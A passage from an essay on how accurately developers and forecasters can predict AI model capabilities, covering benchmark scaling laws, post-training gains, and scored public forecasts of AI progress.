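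On a hypothetical test with four options per question, c is 0.25 and a is 0.75. If k is 10 per unit of loss, the slope at the midpoint is a × k / 4 = 1.875, so an error of 0.02 in the loss forecast moves the predicted accuracy by 0.0375, or 3.75 percentage points. The same error moves accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point when the loss is 0.4 above the midpoint, where the model does little better than guess, or 0.4 below it, where the model gets nearly everything right. The predicted accuracy is therefore most sensitive to errors in the loss forecast when a model has partly acquired an ability, and a developer aiming at a capability window is likely to be working in that range.

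The steepness of this curve, k, varies considerably between benchmarks. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu et al., 2024) fitted the curve to eight benchmarks and got values of k from 2.2 to 12.7. An error of 0.02 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by about one percentage point at the midpoint of the flattest curve, and by almost five at the midpoint of the steepest. Accuracy is even more sensitive to some measures of loss. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, a model with a loss of 0.69 on one such measure scored no better than chance, while a model with a loss of 0.65 scored 83%.

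Scores are also hard to extrapolate from the flat end of the curve, because if all the small models score at chance, there is no trend to extend. Marin notes that benchmark scores in the Delphi series stay near chance below about 10²¹ operations, even as the models assign steadily higher probability to the right answers. Marin therefore fits its curves to the probabilities and converts them to scores only at the end.

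### How close the predictions came

OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with a thousand times less compute (recounted in Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*). It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes more smoothly than the pass rate itself, but models with the same average logarithm can have different average pass rates. For example, a model that solves each of two problems half the time has the same average logarithm as one that solves the first a quarter of the time and the second always, but their average pass rates are 50% and 62.5%. OpenAI also noted that a larger model can do worse on a single problem even when the overall trend is smooth.

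Bhagia and colleagues ran a more detailed test on OLMo 2, a family of open models. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each with four different amounts of data. From these they predicted the scores of one model with 7 billion parameters and another with 13 billion. The whole ladder cost about 1% of the compute that went into the two large models, and its biggest run used roughly an eightieth of the compute of the 7-billion model. The errors, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

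| Benchmark | Subject | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many fields | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | Sensible endings to short scenes | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 5.2 | 3.7 |
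| ARC-Easy | School science | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The forecasts were within about 2 points on the first four benchmarks but missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. The two largest misses were on the ARC tests, where the models did better than predicted, which is the kind of error that matters most for safety. The researchers had also left out two further benchmarks as too noisy, so the table makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is.

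An error of a few points in a forecast can correspond to a large difference in compute. On the curves that Bhagia and colleagues fitted to MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter model would have needed about twice its compute to score 2 points higher and about fifteen times its compute to score 7 points higher, assuming that its size and data grew in proportion. The curves differ for other benchmarks, but a developer that based its compute budget on a forecast with a 7-point error could end up with a budget that was much too large or too small.

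Developers can get some warning of which forecasts will fail. On benchmarks where a small model's loss varied most across its last ten checkpoints, predictions of the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from its loss also tended to be least accurate (a correlation of 0.82). Using more compute for the ladder of small models also helps. The MMLU forecast was off by 1.3% of the true score with the full ladder, which took about 3% as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter model, and by about 12% with a ladder that took 0.1% as much.

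Krajewski and colleagues argue that the detour through loss is itself a source of error, because a mistake in predicting the loss grows on the way to accuracy. They fitted accuracy directly to training compute C:

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled the results so that random guessing scored zero. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the runs that used less compute, and predicted the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much. The average error across twelve benchmarks was about 2 points, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. In a separate comparison, predicting scores directly gave an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the method that predicts loss first gave average errors of 4.4 and 4.7.

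Bhagia and colleagues had also tried a single-step formula and found it less reliable than two steps. Differences between the studies could explain this. Krajewski and colleagues kept 20 tokens per parameter in their main experiments, extrapolated a fairly short distance, and fitted only models that scored at least 5 points above chance. Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated much further and covered models trained on very different amounts of data. I would not expect the 2-point average error to hold for a model a hundred times larger than anything the developer has trained.

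*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on the records of 144 open training runs instead of choosing a formula. NeuNeu takes a model's scores from the first 20% of a run, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual words, and predicts its scores for the remaining 80%. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the curves were given the true loss at each later point. NeuNeu also gives a range with each forecast, which is more useful to a cautious developer than a single number. The ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 77.6%.

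These errors look small partly because scores on such tasks don't vary much. On the main benchmarks, always guessing the average score from earlier runs would have missed by only 2 to 9 points. NeuNeu also can't help a developer choose a model's size, because it needs the first fifth of the run. It would suit a developer willing to start a run and stop it early if the forecast went above the window.

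### Tasks that follow no simple curve

All these averages depend on which tasks the researchers picked. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

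The same task could also scale differently for different research groups. CommonsenseQA gave a clean trend in one group's models and an up-and-down pattern in another's, which had used fewer answer choices. The text used to measure loss also mattered. In one comparison of two training datasets, measuring loss on computer code instead of ordinary web text reversed which dataset seemed to give better scores at the same loss. Lourie and colleagues say that their result describes current practice and that improved methods may predict scores better. But a developer can't assume that a new test will follow a regular trend.

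In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and found one reason that scores are hard to predict. A model gets credit for a question only if it gives the right option a higher probability than every wrong option. A model that gives the right option 30% is marked correct if the three wrong options get 25%, 25% and 20%, but wrong if they get 45%, 15% and 10%. To predict the score, a developer therefore has to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with scale, and those probabilities fluctuate.

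Loss is much easier to forecast than a benchmark score because it depends only on the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Computing a multiple-choice score also requires considering only the listed options, picking the most probable one, and marking it right or wrong, and each of these steps weakens the relationship with scale.

Bhagia and colleagues tried to fix this by using a loss that takes the wrong options into account. The new loss predicted accuracy somewhat better than the old one and was about as easy to predict from model size and data. But its values fall in a narrow range, so small errors in predicting it led to large errors in predicted accuracy, and the overall error rose from about 4 points to between 5 and 6. The new loss helped on some tasks, including OpenBookQA, where the error for the 13-billion-parameter model fell to 0.1 points. On MMLU,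 where the ordinary method had been nearly perfect, the error rose to about 10 points.

Averaging over many questions gives smoother curves, but a clean overall trend can combine groups of test items that improve at different rates, as Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. A forecast of the average therefore doesn't predict the model's capability profile, which a capability window depends on.

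### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The worst case for a developer is an ability that small models lack entirely and a larger one turns out to have. Wei and colleagues drew attention to such "emergent" abilities in 2022, and researchers have argued since about how real the jumps are. Sceptics reply that the jump often comes from the scoring. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model has to get all of them right, and its success on each step is independent of the rest:

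| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The ability to do a single step improves steadily from row to row, while the score for the whole task stays near zero and then climbs fast. A developer who had measured single steps could have predicted the jump. But a model that completes a dangerous task 82% of the time is dangerous even if its single-step ability improved steadily.

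Better scoring doesn't remove every jump, and some researchers link the remaining ones to thresholds in the loss. Bhagia and colleagues found a clear example in the OLMo 2 models. They normally scored a model by checking which answer text it found most probable. When they listed the options and asked for a letter instead, accuracy stayed at chance early in training, then rose quickly, then grew slowly. For a given model, the rise came at the same point in training on every benchmark, about 70,000 steps into a run of 928,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The small ladder models never reached this stage, so their results showed no sign of the jump. The researchers could forecast the final MMLU score to within half a point, but only by using checkpoints of the large models from after the jump, up to a quarter of the way through one run and halfway through the other.

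The most promising recent idea is to make the test easier until small models can do some of it. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model that had the solution influence each word of the answer. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored close to zero without any, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. That allowed the researchers to fit one S-curve to both:

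accuracy = S-curve of (β₁ × log compute + β₂ × help + β₃)

with a fitted floor and ceiling. Setting the help to zero then gives a forecast for the real test.

For the Delphi models on GSM8K, a forecast with hints used only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of the model trained with 10²³, which was 25.9%, to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models came out 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the final compute only reduced the error to 12 points. On the AIME mathematics competition, an ordinary curve fitted to two small models predicted almost 100% for a larger model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

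This is good evidence that much of the apparent unpredictability comes from tests that are too hard for the small models. It is weaker evidence that a developer could have made the same forecasts in real time, because van Adrichem and colleagues were predicting results that already existed. Random variation between training runs also affected accuracy. The Delphi forecasts had an average error of 3.3 points when they used several runs at most compute levels, each started from different random numbers. With only Marin's original runs, one at most levels, the average error was 10.2 points. The method also requires a correct, readable solution to every problem.

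### What a forecast for a safety plan would need

Apart from GPT-4, the models in these score forecasts had at most 32 billion parameters. Bhagia and colleagues used the same ladder to predict scores for the largest OLMo 2 model, which is that size. Their errors were larger than for the smaller models but stayed within 3 points on the steadier tasks. Leading companies train with far more compute and publish few of their forecasts, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies' forecasts are more or less accurate than these.

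The tests are also easier than the tasks that matter for a safety plan. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), earlier scaling laws for task scores had not been tested on hard reasoning problems such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. Patel and colleagues compared 18 reasoning models on six such benchmarks. Loss on general web text predicted the models' ranking poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). The correlation was 0.81 when they instead measured how well each model predicted the next word in expert solutions, giving more weight to the informative words. In a separate test on training runs, measures of this kind roughly halved the error in extrapolating across an 18-fold range of compute.

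Patel and colleagues' method needs expert solutions, as the hinting method does. These are easy to get for competition mathematics. But for the alignment research that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, people often can't say what a correct solution would look like, so a developer would have no reliable solution to show the model. The skills that set the lower edge of the handover window are therefore among the hardest to forecast with the best current methods.

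All the forecasts also assume that the training recipe stays the same. The 2026 experiments by Lourie and colleagues assume that two models with the same loss have about the same abilities, which holds only if they were trained on the same data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a set of models on general web text alone, the models still improved on general questions but stayed at chance on code and mathematics. A company building its next model usually changes the data, design and training methods together, so it would have to build a new ladder with the new recipe. That ladder would still cover only pretraining, and reinforcement learning and other post-training would then change the scores again.

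Finally, someone has to decide which score marks the edge of the window. A developer who forecasts that a model will get 62% on a multiple-choice test, give or take 2 points, still doesn't know whether the model can judge safety evidence or escape from a secured computer. The developer would need separate evidence linking scores to those abilities, and any error in that link adds to the error in the forecast.

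## Predicting what post-training adds

Until recently, most language models took about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, developers found ways to scale up the part of post-training that teaches models to reason at length before they answer. This raised scores so much that the loss at the end of pretraining is no longer enough to predict how capable the finished model will be, so a developer aiming at a capability window also has to predict what post-training will add.

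### A better model from less compute

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Each earlier whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the last.

Epoch AI argues that new post-training methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and differs between benchmarks. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken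 more experiments and time, and it was under pressure from competitors. So it probably pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

A smaller pretraining run normally ends with a higher loss, so a forecast from loss alone would probably have placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. A developer that capped training compute to stay within a capability window could have made the same mistake, allowing the stronger GPT-5 while ruling out the weaker GPT-4.5. The amount of compute also depends partly on how it is defined. Epoch AI notes that if a large model generates training data for a small one, it isn't obvious whether the large model's training should count.

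How predictable the gain from post-training is depends partly on where it comes from. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that post-training mostly draws out abilities the pretrained model already has. One post-training update raised the average score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. If this view were completely right, a developer could estimate the gain in advance by testing the pretrained model thoroughly enough.

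*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test, in which an open 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, had 1,024 tries at each problem of a mathematics competition, AIME 2024. The model was right on 16% of single tries and solved 90% of the problems at least once. After reinforcement learning on maths, it was right on 33% of single tries and solved 83% of the problems at least once. The training mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. But on BoxNet, a puzzle about moving boxes, the share of puzzles solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%, and to 67% when the training also included code. A developer who treated the share solved at least once before training as an upper limit would therefore have been about right on AIME but far too low on BoxNet.

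### What a pretraining budget can lead to

Different teams post-train the same base model and get very different scores. One response is to predict how high the scores can go instead of predicting each one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 7,000 sets of results, mostly from open models, on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute C, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models do not exceed. They call this line the capability boundary, and they call its use in choosing a compute budget prescriptive scaling. The line is another S-curve:

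boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

Here y₀ is the floor, L is the distance from floor to ceiling, and a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply.

The researchers weighted errors unequally to fit a high line instead of an average one. A model one point above the line adds 0.98 to the total error, and a model one point below it adds 0.02. One model above therefore balances 49 below, which leaves 2% of models above the line. The researchers avoided fitting the best score at each budget because one unusual model can determine it. For example, a version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on the BBH benchmark, while the next best version scored 36%.

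Zhang and colleagues then divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the boundary on each period and tested it on the next:

| Benchmark | Subject | Boundary at 10²⁴ operations | Result on the next period's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 70% | Held |
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult exam questions | 56% | Held |
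| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Held |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Held |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Moved up somewhat, mostly in the first test |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest competition maths | 54% | Moved up, most clearly in the first test |

"Held" means that the share of new models under the line was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is lenient because the share can't exceed 100%, so a line drawn much too high still passes. A share of 96% also passes, even though twice as many models as intended are then above the line. Averaged over all six tasks, the S-curve missed by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that didn't vary with compute.

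In a separate fit that included newer models, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the dataset. This comparison holds size fixed but not compute, and newer small models often train on much more text, so better post-training probably explains only part of the rise.

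Pretrained models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Post-training therefore adds little to scores on knowledge tests and a lot to scores on reasoning and instruction following. Developers have concentrated reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, especially maths. If they applied it to another checkable skill, such as breaking into computers, I would expect the boundary for that skill to move too, and data from past models would be little help in predicting how far.

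The boundaries did better on a further 2,400 open models released up to March 2026. The old boundaries still lay above the best scores on almost every task, except mainly for large models on MATH Level 5. But the tests of old boundaries on later models covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already used, so a company training its largest model yet would have to extend the curve beyond that range. The method is also little help in predicting a model's capability profile. When the researchers reduced the six scores to independent components, only the first rose clearly with compute.

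### Predicting the rest of a run

Forecasting gets easier once reinforcement learning is under way, because the developer can extend the run's own scores. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) studying how well this works. They fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

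R is the share of problems the model gets right after C units of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is its share at the start. A is the ceiling R would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. In the longest run, B was about 1.7. At that value, a model has made 76% of its total gain at twice C_mid, 91% at four times and 97% at eight times.

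That run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths for 100,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested the model 16 times on each of 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted the curve to the scores up to 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500, when scores often behave irregularly, and extended it to the end of the run. The later scores followed it closely. The estimated ceiling was 64.5% from the halfway fit and 65.5% from a fit to the whole run. With a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the scores up to 45,000. The researchers could therefore predict the final scores after a third to a half of a run. When they repeated a shorter run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points either way, and they adopted 2 points as their margin of error.

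This is about as accurate as the better forecasts from small pretraining runs, but the task is easier. A run well past C_mid has little left to gain, since the curve above adds only 6% of the total between four and eight times C_mid. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. The result also depended on choosing the right formula. A power law fitted to the same first half of the run predicted a ceiling of 100%, but scores were levelling off near 65%.

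Cheng and colleagues tried the harder task of forecasting results on tests from outside the training data. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 maths problems and, in a second run, on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to results up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts were reliable for maths benchmarks and for the average of all benchmarks, but much less reliable for coding and planning.

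Up to step 200, the S-curve was often nearly indistinguishable from a straight line in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. After that, the maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted. It was impossible to tell from the early data which would happen. Estimates of the ceiling were just as uncertain. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the fitted ceiling was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with it measured in training steps.

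### Predicting a new recipe

A developer who changes the recipe has no early scores to extrapolate from, and small changes can have large effects. Khatri and colleagues found that calculating the network's final outputs with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. In their final recipe, removing this change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though the higher precision still helped a larger one. So a developer can't predict a new recipe's results by measuring each change once and adding up the effects.

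Developers can also pick the wrong recipe from short trials, because some methods that lead at first reach a lower ceiling. Fitting the curve to each trial helps them avoid this mistake if training stays stable. The researchers' original recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the model's answers had become so long that the system cut off more than 10% of them. The S-curve can't represent such a breakdown, because it only rises.

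The results also depend on the training data. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, adding 5,000 coding problems raised the model's score at step 200 on AIME 2024, a maths test, from 33% to 46%. The same data can affect two models in opposite ways. After training on the same maths problems, the Qwen model's score on a test of using software tools fell from 31% to 23%, while Google's Gemma 3's score rose from 43% to 53%.

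Changing only the size of the model is easier to forecast. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on maths with one recipe and fitted

log(error rate) = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

where k(N) is how fast a model of size N learns and E(N) sets its starting point. If k were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut the error rate by about 21%. Larger models learned faster, with diminishing returns:

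k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

Here K_max is the fastest possible rate, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. Using only models of up to 32 billion parameters, the researchers closely predicted how fast the 72-billion model would learn. Forecasting its score also requires E(N), because the rate gives only the slope of its improvement. The formula has no ceiling below 100%, which conflicts with the plateau in Khatri and colleagues' much longer run. Tan and colleagues found that the maths training barely improved code and science scores, and that larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

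Reinforcement learning can be predictable over larger increases in compute when the setting is simpler. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted results for runs with up to 100 times more compute in two game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. Its forecasts worked better for Elo, a rating of relative skill also used in chess, than for the average game score. Each of these game-playing systems learned one environment with a clear score, whereas a general-purpose language model trains on many kinds of task at once.

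### What a developer can know before the run

With a fixed recipe, pretraining loss becomes informative again. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study this cheaply. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, and then put a range of them through the same fine-tuning and the same kind of reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Their formula for the final score is

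R = f(loss) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

The first term is the score that a model with a given pretraining loss reaches after a reference amount of reinforcement learning, C_ref. The second term adds a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning beyond C_ref. That number depends on model size N and, more strongly, on the number of pretraining tokens T.

Models with lower loss tended to score higher after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest amount of compute and 0.99 at the largest. Loss predicted scores better after a lot of reinforcement learning than before any. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths. These results are compatible with the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, because the two models had different post-training. A developer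 can use loss to rank its own base models under one recipe, but not to predict how much a better recipe will add.

Before post-training starts, a developer that keeps its recipe can predict which base model will perform best afterward and, from earlier runs, roughly where it will score on familiar tests. The capability boundary estimates how high models with the same pretraining compute have scored. Giving the base model many tries at each problem reveals some of the ability that post-training could make reliable. Trial runs on smaller models can show how quickly a larger one will learn. Meta appears to work this way. Fortune (2026) reports that the company described "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning and said it uses each model generation to validate the last before training a larger one. According to Cheng and colleagues, the steady gains Meta reported were in training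 scores, which show less about skills outside the training tasks.

Developers have to do the training run to find out whether it stays stable, where scores level off, and how untrained skills change. Those skills may include the ones that set the edges of the window. The Qwen and Gemma models both improved at maths, but their tool use changed in opposite directions, so a developer could not have predicted the change in tool use from a good forecast of maths performance.

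## Public forecasts of AI progress scored against results

Companies rarely publish what they expected of a model before they trained it, but several outside groups have published dated, numerical forecasts that can now be scored. Nearly all of these forecasts predict the best result any model will reach by a certain date. They show how accurately informed people have predicted AI progress when they couldn't revise their answers afterwards, but they don't measure aiming error directly, because the forecasters weren't trying to build the models.

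### Experts and superforecasters

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear weapons. Others were superforecasters, people who had ranked among the most accurate in earlier tournaments about world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

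| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many fields) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four errors are closer to one large error than to four separate ones, because anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have forecast too low on every row. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50.

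Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it didn't beat the rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

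The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% reliability that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from members of the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Measured in doublings, about nine tenths of the growth that the experts expected by the end of the year had already happened.

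The panel also underestimated progress in mathematics. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He had forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

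The FrontierMath comparison is imperfect because the September score comes from a different version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. But models had already passed Todd's 32% before the update.

The largest miss in Todd's review came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an open maths problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize) in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and making original discoveries.

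### A survey that came close

A different group did much better at forecasting 2025. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked people to forecast results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 respondents. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. Some also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

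| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
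| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

RE-Bench scores are scaled so that the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1. The median forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and 7 points too high on a third. Epoch AI's review originally used a result of 66.3% for OSWorld, but this was later corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error to about 13 points. The largest error was 20 points, on Cybench.

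On average, about 81% of the ranges contained the result, close to the intended 80%. For hacking, however, 30% of the ranges missed the result. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend on Cybench. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would invite scrutiny, so part of the error came from predicting what companies would disclose rather than what their models could do.

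The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned under its safety framework, which is closer to asking when a model will cross the edge of a capability window. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and both happened. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the median respondent gave only a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high, which also happened. Many respondents had reasoned that models would struggle to invent new threats, but a model could also meet the threshold by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and these respondents underestimated how soon that would happen.

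Survey respondents who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 scored slightly worse than the rest, though the difference could be chance. The survey therefore doesn't show that people who expect rapid progress forecast better, even though its median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for a year later.

### Forecasters who followed the trend

Cotra, who came third in that survey, started her 2026 forecasts from the measured trend in time horizons. On January 14, the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Recent progress looked faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

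In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though with great uncertainty. If the horizon had grown at a steady exponential rate from five hours in mid-January to 24 hours at the end of December, it would have reached 12 hours only in late July. Rather than rely on the exact figure, Cotra pointed out that the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take people more than eight hours. By March she expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

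That revision may have gone too far. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the November update from Kinniment and colleagues at METR, recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours, that rate gives about 50 hours at the end of December, which would be above the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and about half her March guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

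The best-known forecast to overestimate the pace of AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It described progress through 2027 with many specific numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, compared those numbers with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated in February that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months.

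Software engineering was one of the slower areas. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction.

The grade depends heavily on how the writers calculate it. Coding time horizons advanced at 104% of the pace in a central run of the writers' forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. Averaging all the individual predictions instead of grouping them by category raised the overall grade from about 65% to 75%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse guide. In July they revised the main figure to about 75% as more data came in, a change no bigger than the difference between the two ways of averaging.

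In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. The update also dropped old predictions from the evaluation, including the inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the range isn't a straightforward improvement on the earlier grades.

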